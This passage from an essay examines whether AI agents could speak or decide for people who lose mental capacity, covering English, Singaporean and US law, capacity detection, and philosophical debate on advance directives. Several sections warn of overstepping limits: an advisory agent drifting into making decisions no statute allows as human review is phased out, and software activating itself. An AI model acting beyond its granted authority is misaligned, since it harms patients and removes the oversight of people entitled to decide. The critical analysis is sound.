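The last column omits the software because it can't pay damages or appear in court, as the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit points out in *Agentic AI Part II*. The firm expects courts to allocate responsibility using agency law, product liability, contracts and specific statutes. An Air Canada case suggests how they might treat organisations that let software speak for them. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) recounts that the airline's customer service chatbot promised a passenger a price the airline did not want to offer, and the airline had to honour it. The case is a weaker guide to how a court would treat an unpaid neighbour, because it involved a business and its customer.

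#### The record as evidence

This use has the firmest legal basis of the three, because the law already provides for such a record. Under section 4 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, anyone deciding for a person who lacks capacity must consider the person's wishes, and in particular "any relevant written statement made by him when he had capacity". An attorney has the same duty. The statement matters because the driver made it, so it carries the same weight whether the doctor gets it from an AI agent or from a letter the driver left at home.

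In England and Wales, he can also make a binding advance decision to refuse treatment. If he refuses a life-sustaining treatment such as a ventilator, the decision must be in writing, signed and witnessed, and must state that it applies even if his life is at risk. Doctors must follow the decision if it is valid and fits the circumstances. The agent then only needs to deliver the document, which has more legal authority over the use of the ventilator than any AI agent could have under current law.

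A model's paraphrase or prediction is much weaker evidence than the driver's own words, because a court could ask the clinic nurse who witnessed his statement whether he seemed to understand it, but it couldn't usefully question the model.

Suppose the transcript drops the "not" from "not if I'm never coming off it", and the neighbour therefore agrees to a ventilator. The *Mental Capacity Act 2005* protects a decision-maker who has taken the required steps and reasonably believes the decision is in the person's best interests. If the neighbour had also asked the people who knew the driver, the Act would probably protect him. The driver might have a claim against the company, but somebody would have to bring it for him. The neighbour has authority only over health care, so a court might first have to appoint someone else. The company's terms of service may also limit what the driver could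 recover.

#### The agent as the neighbour's tool

The neighbour could also use the agent to search the driver's statements, compare them with a proposed treatment and draft questions for the doctor. This fits the Restatement's view of software as an instrumentality, and the neighbour still makes the decision.

The attorney cannot hand that decision to the software. *Part 1 Persons who lack capacity* of the English statute bars a lasting power of attorney from letting an attorney appoint a substitute or successor. The driver may name a replacement in the document himself, but that replacement must meet the same eligibility rules. The Restatement lets an agent appoint a subagent if the principal has authorised it, but the subagent must also be a person.

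The harder case is a neighbour who formally makes the decision but leaves it to the software. He gets an alert at work, sees the software's recommendation to refuse dialysis, and forwards it to the hospital without reading the reasons. He has the legal power to refuse, but he has not considered the driver's wishes or consulted anyone, so he may lose the protection that English law gives to a reasonable belief. Good software would discourage this by showing him the driver's statement and asking for his own answer before it displays any recommendation. The Singapore researchers had participants answer in this order.

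The driver can also use the power of attorney to give the agent's record more force, even though the agent itself has no legal authority. In England and Wales, an attorney's authority is subject to any "conditions or restrictions specified in the instrument". The driver could require the neighbour to read the recorded statements on a treatment before deciding about it. A neighbour who decided without reading them would then be in breach of a condition of his authority.

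A strict version of the condition could leave the neighbour unable to make any decision if the company has gone bankrupt or its server is down. Adding "if reasonably available" would avoid this. However, a condition that the neighbour must do whatever the agent recommends would make the software the real decision-maker. A court would probably not enforce such a condition, because an attorney's authority is also subject to the duty to act in the person's best interests.

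ElderLawAnswers suggests financial safeguards such as regular accounts to a third party or two signatures on certain transactions. The driver could appoint a human attorney for his finances with these safeguards and let software prepare the accounts. This arrangement would have dealt with the unpaid care home bill without giving the AI agent any power to spend.

#### The agent as adviser to doctors

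If nobody has authority over the treatment, a doctor may have to decide in the driver's best interests, and the agent can supply information. The doctor should be free to disregard that information, for example if it is a statement about permanent dependence on a ventilator and the driver is likely to need one for only two days.

In Singapore, no one acting for a patient has much more influence than this over resuscitation, because neither care plans nor attorneys bind doctors. Sim and colleagues note that doctors are instead asked to consider the patient's best interests. The 62-year-old workshop participant wanted the agent to overrule her doctor, but it could not do so even if Singapore let software serve as an attorney.

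An AI agent that is only supposed to advise could gradually start making decisions. Utah provides an example from another part of medicine. In January 2026, the month its new statute on health care agents took effect, the state began a pilot with the company Doctronic. A chatbot evaluates patients and recommends prescription renewals for nearly 200 drugs for chronic conditions, and the state planned to phase out physicians' review of each case. The state's Medical Licensing Board learned of the pilot only after it launched and called for its immediate suspension in late April, according to Penn LDI's *How AI’s Growing Role in Nursing Raises Questions About Safety* (2026). A state can evidently give software a clinical task without changing who may act as a patient's surrogate. If a hospital likewise phased out its review of an advocate agent's messages, the agent could end up making decisions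 that no statute allows it to make.

European data protection law is another obstacle to automatic decisions. *Design-Centered HRI Governance for Healthcare Robots* quotes Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" when these have legal or similarly significant effects. Explicit consent is one of the exceptions, but consent the driver gave at 74 may not cover a decision about his ventilator at 80, when he can no longer withdraw it.

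#### Crossing a border

The neighbour's authority may not be recognised abroad, even though the agent's software can work in any country. According to a law firm's note on Mondaq, English courts should accept a Hong Kong enduring power of attorney, but Hong Kong would not automatically recognise an English lasting power of attorney. If the driver had a stroke while visiting Hong Kong, the neighbour might have trouble acting for him. An agent that carries evidence and claims no authority has a modest practical advantage here, because it could still show the doctors a dated and signed statement of what he wanted, whatever the statement's legal force.

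### Should the law recognise roboagents?

*The Roboagents Are Coming!*, an essay in the Hastings Center Report, introduces the term "roboagents" for chatbots that people authorise to make medical decisions for them after they lose capacity. These are AI proxies in the terms used here. The essay considers models including a personal AI companion and a chatbot with no training on the patient's values. It examines tensions over autonomy, bias, consent, family trust and doctors' well-being, and calls for legal clarity and ethical guidance.

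The case for giving an agent legal authority is strongest for people who have nobody to appoint. If the driver's neighbour moved away, the alternative to an agent might be a guardian who had never met him. An agent he had instructed for years would at least have some information about him, and it would be available at any hour.

Another argument rests on self-determination. Adults can appoint a forgetful brother or an impulsive friend, and nobody first tests how well that person predicts their choices. If the law respects a choice of surrogate because the person made it, the driver could reasonably ask why it should not respect his choice of software. This argument extends even to a chatbot that knows nothing about him, since people may appoint someone they barely know. But that chatbot's answers would come largely from its developer's training and default settings, so he would in effect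 be choosing a company's view of when people like him should die. His choice would deserve much respect only if he understood this.

Powell argues more broadly that agency law should recognise autonomous systems as persons. The Restatement's comment calls programs instrumentalities only "at present", and Powell argues that its drafters were thinking of simple programs, not systems that can respond to situations they weren't built for. Powell wrote as a law student at Duke, before the current generation of AI agents, and used examples such as self-driving cars. Systems have since become far more capable, which strengthens the factual part of the argument.

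But legal personhood would not be enough to let an AI agent make medical decisions. Parliament reserved welfare decisions for human beings, so English law excludes trust corporations from making them, even though they are legal persons that can own property and pay damages. Software with the legal status of a company would be excluded too. Anyone who favours roboagents has to explain why one should be allowed to decide about a ventilator when a trust corporation may not.

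Accountability is another problem. *AI Agents are not ready* notes that agency law assumes one principal and one agent, while an AI agent's behaviour depends on the company that trained the model, the firm that runs it, the developer of the application, the suppliers of its tools and the user. The user has no contract with most of these companies. If the driver's agent wrongly refused dialysis, each company could blame another. The company that trained the model may also have replaced it since the driver appointed it, which would make it doubtful that the agent making the decision is the one he chose.

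The usual ways of controlling a human agent may not work well either. Kolt (2026) argues that incentives, monitoring and enforcement might be ineffective for AI agents that make uninterpretable decisions at unprecedented speed and scale. Speed and scale matter less for one patient than for a marketplace. But a human agent who neglects the patient risks a lawsuit and the contempt of his neighbours, and these risks give software no reason to be careful. A legislature could instead pressure the operator by making it strictly liable and requiring insurance. That would solve much of the compensation problem, though money is a poor remedy when someone dies because treatment was wrongly refused.

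Some critics base their objections on how current chatbots perform. The University of Miami Miller School of Medicine's *Putting AI to the Test* describes a study that gave five chatbots three clinical scenarios, one of which used a chatbot as a medical surrogate. The researchers concluded that chatbots still cannot make independent ethical decisions. Three scenarios are weak evidence for such a general conclusion, and newer models might do better. The objections about accountability would remain even if a model gave excellent answers.

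Legal debate about AI for people who lack capacity is still young. Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues (2025), in *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?*, found 16 publications on software that predicts patients' choices, half of them commentaries, and concluded that the legal implications still need study. Proposals for AI agents in general differ on the role of agency law. Hyperdimensional's *A Legal Framework for AI Agents* favours updating agency law over time and creating a new kind of venue for disputes about AI agents. Desai and Riedl think it is wrong to apply agency law directly to software. They would use the law to specify harms, which engineers would then work to avoid through access controls and training. They also find that computer science research on AI alignment lacks the duties of loyalty and avoiding conflicts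 of interest, and they want to add them.

Their approach suits an advocate agent well, because the driver can benefit from loyal software without anyone deciding whether the software is a person. Surrogate law already contains some useful specifications. Utah bars the owners, operators, employees and contractors of a person's nursing home from acting as that person's health care agent, unless they are family or otherwise close to the person. Nolo lists similar bars in other states and explains that treatments are sometimes withheld because of concerns about time or cost. A rule for advocate agents could likewise stop a care home or insurer from running the agent of anyone whose care it provides or pays for.

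A legislature could also help the driver with a much smaller reform than recognising roboagents. It could require hospitals to check for a patient's recorded statements before making a serious decision, set a standard for showing who made them and when, and protect doctors who rely on them in good faith. People without an attorney would benefit most, since the doctor may otherwise know nothing about them. They would still need a human to decide for them, and the statute would have to specify who.

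## Who decides that capacity has been lost, and what does the agent do then?

The driver's agent may act only while he lacks capacity for the decision at issue, so someone has to tell the software when that is. Activation is the event that lets the agent begin to speak or act for him, and a matching event must stop it when he recovers. The workshop participants in Singapore wanted the agent to stay fixed after activation, but Sim and colleagues do not say who would certify the loss of capacity or what should happen if capacity returned.

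### Why one switch is not enough

Capacity can differ between decisions and change from week to week, so the simplest design, a single switch that somebody turns on when the driver "loses capacity", would work poorly. Suppose that at 77 he can no longer follow the sale of his flat, because he keeps forgetting that he would have nowhere to go back to. He still knows that he hates porridge and wants his lunch late. Turning the switch on might lead the care home to ask the agent about his meals instead of asking him, but leaving it off would stop the agent from telling anyone what he had said about moving. If he then broke his hip and became delirious after the operation, he might be unable to decide anything for a week and be back to his usual state the week after.

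In English law, section 11 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* lets an attorney make welfare decisions only where the person lacks capacity or the attorney reasonably believes so. The neighbour would have to ask himself this again for each new decision, rather than settling it once.

Singapore comes closer to having a clear point at which an attorney's authority begins. *Using a Lasting Power of Attorney*, guidance from the Ministry of Social and Family Development (MSF), allows an attorney to act only after a doctor has certified the loss of capacity. In the Office of the Public Guardian's *Medical Report for Activation of Lasting Power of Attorney (LPA)* (2021), the doctor states whether the patient has capacity for "personal welfare" matters and whether any incapacity is likely to be permanent. But personal welfare includes both where to live and consent to medical and dental treatment,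 according to MSF's *Medical report template for LPA transactions*. No box on the form is accurate for a patient who can agree to a filling but cannot weigh up a heart valve operation. The doctor can explain this in the space for reasons, but an AI agent that relied only on the ticked box would miss the explanation.

### Activating the agent for one decision

A better record covers a single decision, as in this invented example.

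| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Whether to have the heart valve replaced |
| Finding | The driver lacks capacity for this decision; nobody has assessed him for any other |
| Evidence | On two mornings, with his hearing aids in, he could not say what might happen if he refused |
| Assessor | His family doctor, whom he named at set-up |
| Duration | One month, unless the assessor renews it |
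| Challenge | He or anyone on his list can ask for a second doctor |

The dementia care design by Medda and Gong could hold such a record. It keeps a person's capacity for a particular decision separate from permission for a particular action, so a finding about their capacity to decide on the heart valve would not by itself let the agent send anything. People judge capacity, and the software checks that a valid record exists.

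Evidence that someone has lost capacity has to concern the specific decision they face, because what they need to understand depends on the choice. *When AI Becomes A Friend* (Bolwig, 2026) discusses how English courts might assess someone's capacity to use an AI companion, and notes that the Court of Appeal has warned against applying a fixed checklist in the abstract. A low score on a memory test would be weak evidence that the driver can't decide about his heart valve operation, because he might forget the date and still understand that the operation could kill him.

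The driver could choose an assessor in the way the *Uniform Power of Attorney Act* allows. The Act lets a person name someone to determine in writing that he has become incapacitated, and it gives the named person access to the medical information needed. If the named person can't or won't do it, a physician can, or in some states a psychologist. The driver could name his family doctor, with any doctor who doesn't work for the care home as a backup. The Act would also let him name the person who will hold his power of attorney, but that person would then decide when their own power begins.

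The Act is less helpful to someone who disagrees with the assessor. According to its official comment, the backup procedure can't be used to challenge a finding by the person the principal named. The dispute might have to go to court, which many people sign a power of attorney to avoid. An agent for the driver should have an easier route, such as an assessment by a second doctor within three days. Until then, the agent could keep showing his statements, with a note that he disputes the finding.

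The driver can only challenge a finding he knows about. British government guidance, *Use a lasting power of attorney*, requires welfare attorneys to tell the person's friends, family and care staff when they start making decisions. The agent's first message should go to the driver himself, ideally with somebody there to explain it.

The expiry date makes recovery the default, because the agent's authority over that decision lapses unless someone renews the finding of incapacity. A finding of delirium might last three days and a finding of advanced dementia six months, but a busy doctor may forget to renew either one. The named assessor may also be unavailable at night, so if the driver is unconscious, the doctor treating him should be able to activate the agent for a day or two. That doctor can't gain much by abusing this power, since activating the agent only retrieves what the driver said.

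### Authority now, later or in stages

American lawyers have long disagreed about whether a power of attorney should take effect on signing or "spring" into effect when the person becomes incapacitated.

Authority that takes effect immediately avoids delay over proving incapacity. It is the default under the *Uniform Power of Attorney Act*, and the Transparency Project's *Lasting powers of attorney in the news* explains that an English power over finances can also be used before any loss of capacity, for instance by someone going abroad. The person who granted the power can then watch how the attorney acts and stop them if they do badly. *Springing Powers of Attorney* (2015), an American law review article, calls this a "test drive".

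The attorney can misuse the power from the first day. The article gives the invented example of an 82-year-old widow whose daughter downloads a form and gets her to sign it. The daughter loses her job, gambles, empties the widow's accounts and sells her house. The article puts the loss at $145,768, the average in a study of 79 cases of financial abuse of older people by relatives, friends, neighbours or carers. This figure covers more than powers of attorney and doesn't measure how often attorneys steal. Even a judge's approval doesn't guarantee that an attorney will be honest. In a real case the article cites, a city council member who held a power of attorney and had a judge's authorisation to manage an incapacitated person's business affairs was charged with stealing $248,000.

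A springing power prevents the attorney from acting until the person needs help, but it can also delay them once help is needed. ElderLawAnswers warns that proving the triggering event has happened takes time, doctors may be slow to provide documents, banks may question the proof, and relatives may dispute it. In Singapore, MSF says that the public guardian's office cannot make other organisations accept a power of attorney, and that those organisations may set their own conditions. The bank CIMB, for example, requires the medical report to state the doctor's opinion on capacity clearly and to be legible if handwritten. Florida has largely stopped allowing springing powers. Under the Florida Senate's *When power of attorney is effective* (2025), a power that depends on a future event is ineffective, with narrow exceptions.

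Springing powers also protect against abuse less well than they seem to. The widow's thinking was already in decline when she signed, so a springing power might have taken effect soon afterwards. On one of the standard American forms, the attorney certifies under penalty of perjury that the triggering event has happened, and banks may rely on that certification. The protection therefore ends when the person can no longer look out for themselves. According to the official comment on the *Uniform Power of Attorney Act*, anyone trustworthy enough to hold a springing power should be trustworthy enough to hold an immediate one.

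Many people want the delay anyway, for privacy and control. In a 2002 survey that the comment cites, 61 percent of lawyers said their clients preferred immediate powers and 23 percent said their clients preferred springing ones, but 89 percent thought the law should allow both. The figures on client preferences are lawyers' impressions, and the clients might have answered differently. *Springing Powers of Attorney* adds that some people sign an immediate power but hide it from the person it appoints, who may learn of it only in a crisis. The article suggests that a springing power might make such people more willing to discuss their wishes.

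The comment's argument about trust doesn't apply well to software. If the driver trusts his neighbour at 74, he has some reason to trust him at 80. But the company behind his agent will probably have replaced the language model several times by then, so trying the agent at 74 gives him only weak evidence about the later version.

Gradual transfer is a third possibility, in which the agent receives its powers one at a time. At first it might show the driver's statements to his doctor only while he is in the room and can correct it. Later it might send a statement to the hospital once he has approved the message. It would act without him only for decisions he can no longer make. He could then catch mistakes while he is still able to, and his doctors would get used to the agent before they had to rely on it. The risk is that each step looks too small to question, and the agent ends up working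 alone without anybody having decided that it should. To prevent this, each step should need its own approval, and the agent should return to the previous step on a set date unless somebody renews that approval.

For the driver, it seems best for some of the agent's powers to start when he signs and others later. The agent can't spend his money, so the main risk of abuse is disclosure. Letting it show his statements in his presence from the day he signs carries little risk, although he would have to loosen his original time limit. Sending alerts and pointing out conflicts without him can wait until an assessor has recorded that he lacks capacity for the decision.

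### Should the agent detect the decline itself?

An agent that talks to the driver every day might notice a problem months before his doctor does. If it could activate itself, nobody would have to wait for an appointment.

Suppose a company runs an imaginary detector on 1,000 older people living at home, 20 of whom have lost capacity for the decision in question. The detector's sensitivity is 90 percent, so it flags 18 of the 20. Its specificity is 95 percent, so it also wrongly flags 5 percent of the 980 people who still have capacity, which is 49 people. Of the 67 people it flags, only about 27 percent have lost capacity.

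| Group of 1,000 | Lack capacity | Rightly flagged | Missed | Wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living at home | 20 | 18 | 2 | 49 | 27% |
| In hospital | 300 | 270 | 30 | 35 | 89% |

The second row shows the same detector in a hospital where 30 percent of patients lack capacity, a rate within the range Funer and Hempeler cite for key medical decisions. Most of the flags are now right, although the detector is no better. An accuracy figure from a hospital could therefore badly mislead someone who plans to use the detector in people's homes.

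Repeated testing adds more false flags. If the detector ran once a month and its errors were independent, about 450 of the 980 people who still had capacity would get at least one false flag within a year. If the errors instead came from something lasting, such as a stammer or a second language, the same 49 people would get a false flag every month.

These figures reasonably support using the detector to decide whom to assess, since a doctor could find 18 of the 20 by seeing 67 people instead of 1,000. But letting the detector activate the agent would be hard to justify, because the software could then lock 49 people out of their own records.

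Real detectors may do worse. Medda and Gong suggest that software could compare a person's voice, movement, physical measurements and use of devices with their usual pattern. They name several machine learning methods for future work but tested none. They also discuss transient ischaemic attack, a brief interruption of the brain's blood supply that can affect thinking. They report that machine learning studies in this area vary widely and commonly lack external validation, which is a check on people whose data were not used to build the detector.

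Conversation can also mislead an agent about a person's capacity. *How to End Our Stories* (Toomey, 2021) summarises medical work on Alzheimer's disease, which varies widely between people. Judgement and abstract thinking often suffer early, while social skills can last for years, so people may seem more capable than they are. An agent that relied on conversation might therefore miss someone who is fluent and friendly but can no longer judge a house sale, or flag someone who forgets names but can still judge one.

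Even perfect detection of decline would not establish incapacity, because decline is measured against the person's former ability, while capacity depends on what a particular decision demands. A retired accountant might lose much of her ability and still understand the sale of her house. The *Uniform Power of Attorney Act* also takes help into account, counting an impairment as incapacity only if the person can't manage "even with the use of technological assistance". If the driver can follow his bills when software sets them out one at a time, he may still have capacity to handle them, though his unaided performance has declined.

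An unwise choice doesn't prove incapacity. Bolwig makes this point about people with intense attachments to AI companions, and it also applies to a man who suddenly gives money to a donkey sanctuary. A detector that looks for departures from routine would flag him, but his interests may simply have changed.

There is also no agreed standard for judging a detector's accuracy. Toomey cites research in which clinicians reached significantly different judgements of capacity in people with dementia, so a detector trained on their verdicts would learn their disagreements. Toomey also surveyed 235 older Americans online and interviewed 25 in retirement communities. Nearly all wanted to keep the power to decide until dementia had broken the continuity of their life story and they were no longer the same person. The legal test is based on mental abilities instead, so they might lose the right to make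 a decision sooner. The sample was small and limited, but the answers show that where to draw the line is partly a question of values, which better sensors can't settle.

In Medda and Gong's design, a worried carer's message can open a case for review but cannot change anyone's permissions or prove a clinical condition. A detector's flag should have the same status. If the driver's agent noticed signs that he was losing capacity, it could still tell him, suggest an assessment and, if he had agreed to this at set-up, inform his doctor. He would also have to agree to the monitoring, which needs far more data about him than a record of his wishes does.

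### Locking and unlocking his preferences

While the driver has capacity, he can change anything in his record. Once an assessor finds that he can no longer change his ventilator statement with understanding, the software locks that statement and leaves the others open. The assessor has to ask whether he understands that he is changing an instruction doctors may rely on later, which is slightly different from whether he could decide about a ventilator today. After the statement is locked, staff can add what he says about it only as a new observation, as at a review. Whether the earlier wish should then prevail is a harder question.

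Locking the driver's statement by mistake is a serious error. The legal publisher LAG notes that an English donor can revoke a lasting power of attorney at any time while they have the capacity to do so, and the driver should have the same control over his agent. The software should therefore record any change he tries to make while the statement is locked. If a second doctor later finds that he had capacity at the time, the change can take effect from the day he made it.

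The lock should come off when the driver recovers. In Singapore, according to MSF, an attorney must step aside if the person regains capacity, but the power of attorney stays valid in case they lose capacity again. The ministry's medical report template covers "deactivation" as well as activation, so a doctor can certify the recovery. A recovered patient who needs such a report to deal with his bank might have to rely on the attorney to arrange it, even though the attorney would then lose control. The driver, and any nurse who sees that he is thinking clearly again, should therefore be able to ask for the assessment.

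Once it is unlocked, the agent should show him what it told people while he was ill and what they decided. He can then correct anything that others added. He may also change his mind because of what he has learned since he set up the agent. For example, if he spent four days on a ventilator during his delirium, he might find that he could bear it, or be more certain that he couldn't.

Some information has to stay current even while his preferences are locked.

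| What needs updating | Who may update it | What must not change |
|---|---|---|
| Telephone numbers and addresses | Clinic staff or the neighbour, with a second person confirming | Who may receive information |
| Diagnosis, medicines and prognosis | The clinicians treating him | His own words |
| Security repairs and new models | The company, with an outside tester | His statements and the agent's limits |

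The second person should confirm any change to the neighbour's telephone number with the neighbour directly, or through the old number if it still works. Otherwise, the cousin could pass off his own number as the neighbour's and receive the driver's private messages.

A new medical fact can make a locked statement apply. The driver refused a ventilator only if doctors did not expect him to breathe unaided again, so his refusal could take effect if his prognosis worsens. Clinicians have to be able to record a new prognosis, but the record should show who changed it and why, so that the neighbour can ask for a second opinion.

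Repairs can change the agent's behaviour without changing the record. For example, a new model may fail to find a statement that the old one found. Medda and Gong's design suspends automation after any change to the model, its tools or its rules until the relevant tests pass again. During that time, the hospital would need the paper copy.

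## Should the agent hold to earlier wishes when the person now wants something else?

The Singapore participants wanted their agent to stay fixed after they lost capacity, but a person can go on expressing wishes long afterwards. Suppose the driver is now 80 and has advanced dementia. He no longer remembers his wife or the buses, but he sings along to the radio and enjoys his late lunch. Then his lungs fail. His doctors could put him on a ventilator, but they don't expect him to breathe unaided again, and at 74 he made a statement refusing a ventilator in exactly that situation. When the nurse asks if he wants help with his breathing, he grips her hand and says "Don't let me die." An assessor has found that he lacks capacity for this decision, so the software has locked the old statement. Should the agent still show it to the doctors, and should it press them to follow it?

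Philosophers have argued about a similar case since the 1990s. Andrew Firlik, a medical student, met a woman with Alzheimer's disease, whom he called Margo, and described her as "undeniably one of the happiest people" he had ever known. In his 1993 book *Life's Dominion*, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin imagined that Margo had signed a directive refusing lifesaving treatment if she developed dementia, and now needed that treatment. He also considered a version in which the directive asked doctors to kill her. *The Importance of Being Important* (2009), a discussion of the book, explains that the case is hard because Margo was fully competent when she signed and her dementia is permanent, so she will never be able to look back and say which wish was right.

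### Does an old decision still bind?

Dworkin thought that respect for Margo's autonomy required doctors to follow the directive. He had already given the main argument in *Autonomy and the Demented Self* (Dworkin, 1986), an essay about why anyone should respect a choice that looks bad for the person making it. One answer, which he calls the evidentiary view, is that people usually know their own interests best. On this view, a directive about dementia deserves little respect because its writer has never had dementia.

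But the evidentiary view fails even for healthy people. We let people smoke even when they believe they would be better off stopping, and we let a patient turn down treatment so that someone else can have it. Dworkin concludes that autonomy mainly protects people's ability to shape their lives according to their own values. He calls this the integrity view. The way a life ends is part of its shape, so a person with capacity may decide how others should treat them after they lose capacity. Precedent autonomy is the authority of that earlier decision over what the person wants later.

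Dworkin tests the idea on a Jehovah's Witness who has signed a document refusing blood transfusions, even if he later begs for one. If the man begs while he still has capacity, doctors should give him the blood, because he has changed his mind. But if he begs while deranged by the accident that made the transfusion necessary, and will be appalled by the transfusion once he recovers his reason, Dworkin thinks giving him the blood would violate his autonomy.

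Perhaps the man's future regret, rather than his loss of capacity, explains this verdict. Dworkin replies that we would give blood to a man who begged for it with full capacity, even if we were sure he would regret it the next day. This shows that regret alone does not justify withholding the blood, but the example might still be convincing because it combines regret with incapacity. To test incapacity without later regret, we would need a patient who will never recover capacity. Margo is such a patient, and people disagree about her case. *Autonomy and the Moral Authority of Advance Directives* defends the opposite view, that respecting someone's autonomy means honouring only the desires they still have, and answers the argument from temporary incapacity separately.

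Even if Dworkin is right, his argument supports a fixed agent only if the person actually made a decision with their present circumstances in mind. Dworkin refuses to infer such a decision from someone's habits or character, because autonomy doesn't entitle other people to construct the life they think would suit that person. This counts against an agent that extends the driver's statements to new situations. It also casts some doubt on the ventilator statement, since the driver was thinking of his wife's three weeks and may never have imagined being content without any memory of her. If he worked through a scenario at set-up that combined a ventilator with advanced dementia, the agent should show his answer.

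Dworkin also defines capacity differently from the law, as the ability to organise a life around coherent values rather than to understand one particular decision. In his view, someone with mild dementia whose choices are fairly stable and in character keeps the right to make them, including bad ones. So a finding that the driver cannot weigh up a heart valve operation would not be enough to give his old wishes priority over his new ones.

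Dworkin admits that his argument has "austere consequences", because doctors who followed it would refuse to treat a man who is pleading for treatment if he had signed a document years ago refusing it. Dworkin allows that the doctors may have good reasons to treat the man anyway, but he thinks doing so would override the man's autonomy.

### Does present contentment matter more?

The law professor Rebecca Dresser argues in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995) for setting the directive aside when it would hasten the death of patients who can still enjoy and take part in their lives. She reasons that the interests of incapacitated patients depend on the physical and mental capacities they have now. In a 1986 passage quoted in Franklin-Hall's *Remaining True to Ourselves* (2024), she calls it "nonsense" to claim that dignity and privacy affect the well-being of many patients with severely compromised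 mental abilities.

In *Life's Dominion*, Dworkin distinguishes two kinds of interests. Experiential interests are interests in having pleasant experiences and avoiding unpleasant ones. Critical interests are interests in things that make a life genuinely better, such as achievement or living up to an ideal, and they depend partly on the person's own convictions. As Franklin-Hall explains, Dworkin thinks others should follow a person's former convictions once the person no longer has a view of their life as a whole. On this account, the driver still has an interest in avoiding a death like his wife's, even though he can't remember her.

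One of Franklin-Hall's examples makes it hard to accept Dresser's view in full. Mr Amato, who has Alzheimer's disease, lives fairly contentedly in a care home and walks around its common areas half dressed. The administrators find it easiest not to worry, since he doesn't seem to mind, but his children know he used to consider propriety essential to a dignified life. Many people would want the staff to help him dress, and not only for the children's sake.

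But Mr Amato loses almost nothing by being helped to dress, while following Margo's directive would end her life. One can consistently think that old values still count after a person loses capacity and doubt that they outweigh years of contentment.

If antibiotics cured Margo, she could go back to the life she enjoys, but the driver would be on a ventilator permanently, unable to understand why and perhaps sedated. He might never sing along to the radio again. Dresser's concern for present and future experience could therefore support honoring his old refusal. His doctors should find out what life on the ventilator would be like for him before they treat this as a conflict between his earlier wishes and his present interests.

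Another objection is that severe dementia may change memory and personality so much that the patient is no longer the same person. The driver's statement would then be an instruction about someone else's lungs. Dworkin believes that identity survives even the most serious dementia, but concedes that he would have to abandon many of his conclusions if it didn't.

This objection would affect much more than directives. If the man in the care home is a different person from the driver, it is unclear why he owns the driver's flat or why the neighbour is his attorney. Toomey (2021) accepts part of this in *As Long As I'm Me*, arguing that the right of someone with dementia to dispose of property should depend on whether they are still the same person as before, but he largely leaves health care aside. Franklin-Hall points out that people can also lose a value while keeping enough of their memory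 and personality that hardly anyone would doubt who they are. In those cases, a theory of identity would not resolve the conflict between their earlier and present wishes.

### Can someone with dementia still have values?

In *Respecting the Margins of Agency* (1999), the philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska accepts most of Dworkin's ideas but denies that people with dementia have lost the capacity for autonomy or can no longer form critical interests. In Franklin-Hall's summary, she thinks a person values something if they can give some account of why it is good and recognise that better reasons could change their mind, even if they have no view of their life as a whole. Many people in the middle stages of Alzheimer's disease can do this, and she would treat them like anyone else whose values change over time. In later work she lowers the threshold to caring, a lasting emotional attachment to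 something that doesn't require judging its worth.

If the driver spends the morning looking for the care home's cat and relaxes when he finds it, he probably cares about the cat. If he says "Don't let me die" when he can't get his breath, it is much harder to tell whether he is expressing fear or a lasting attachment to life. A doctor could treat the breathlessness first and ask him again when he is calmer.

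On Jaworska's view, a person's present outlook has complete authority for as long as they can value or care about things, and their former values count only after that. Franklin-Hall rejects this all-or-nothing rule. He describes Ms Bell, who has relatively advanced dementia and takes joy in giving family heirlooms to neighbours and friends. Keeping them in the family used to mean a lot to her, but when her daughter reminds her of this, she makes a joke and changes the subject. If Ms Bell can still understand what she used to value and why, she has revised her view and the old one no longer counts. If she can't, the old value is still hers, and both it and the joy she gets from giving bear on her interests.

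An assessor could therefore ask the driver whether he remembers what happened to his wife and why he refused a ventilator afterwards. If he said "I know what I told you, but I want to live", that would be strong evidence of a new decision and a reason to reassess his capacity. If he can't remember being married, he hasn't reconsidered his refusal. However, Franklin-Hall concentrates on everyday cases and says his conclusions won't settle disputes about life and death.

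Other critics of Dworkin give present wishes weight without requiring much reasoning from the person. *Cognitive Transformation, Dementia, and the Moral Weight of Advance Directives* argues that dementia is a transformative experience and that the preferences it produces are legitimate. It also says that clinical practice already favours these preferences over earlier ones. Unlike new parents, people with advanced dementia usually can't compare their new outlook with their old one, which weakens the argument. *Advance decisions in dementia* bases some right to present autonomy on the "sense of liberty" it provides. This is a good reason not to overrule the driver about lunch, but it's less clear that it could settle whether to use a ventilator, since he would have very little liberty on one.

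### Past and present wishes in law

English law takes both wishes into account without ranking them. Section 4 of the Mental Capacity Act requires anyone judging a person's best interests to consider the person's "past and present wishes and feelings", as well as the beliefs and values that would probably have influenced their decision. The decision-maker would weigh the driver's statement and his plea along with everything else.

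A binding advance decision to refuse the ventilator would give his past wish more force. But under section 25, a refusal is not valid if the person has since done anything "clearly inconsistent" with it still being his fixed decision. The Act requires a person to have capacity to withdraw an advance decision, but this clause doesn't mention capacity. The driver's plea might therefore make the refusal invalid even though he can no longer withdraw it. If there is a dispute, section 26 lets doctors give life-sustaining treatment while they seek a court's decision.

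Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities requires safeguards that respect a person's "rights, will and preferences" and doesn't mention best interests. As Hindley and colleagues note, the committee that monitors the convention rejects any model in which respect for people's choices depends on an assessment of their capacity. It wants states to support people in deciding, and regards advance planning as one way to do this. In a 2014 general comment, the committee added that people should state in their advance directive when it takes effect and when it ends. An agent that starts only when an assessor finds incapacity does not fit well with this position.

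The phrase "will and preferences" doesn't settle the driver's case either, because what he wanted at 74 conflicts with what he seems to want at 80. The psychiatrist George Szmukler reads "will" as a person's settled commitments and "preferences" as their present inclinations, and he would usually give priority to the will when the two conflict. This is close to Dworkin's position and is open to the same objections.

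### Dutch euthanasia directives

Dutch law lets people use a written directive to request euthanasia as well as to refuse treatment. Since 2002, the directive has been able to replace an oral request for euthanasia when a patient can no longer make one. The doctor must still be satisfied that the patient is suffering unbearably with no prospect of improvement and has no reasonable alternative, and an independent doctor must see the patient. De Boer, Coers and colleagues explain in *Seeking consensus on dilemmas related to euthanasia in dementia* (2025) that doctors struggle with these conditions because legislators designed them for patients who can discuss their situation.

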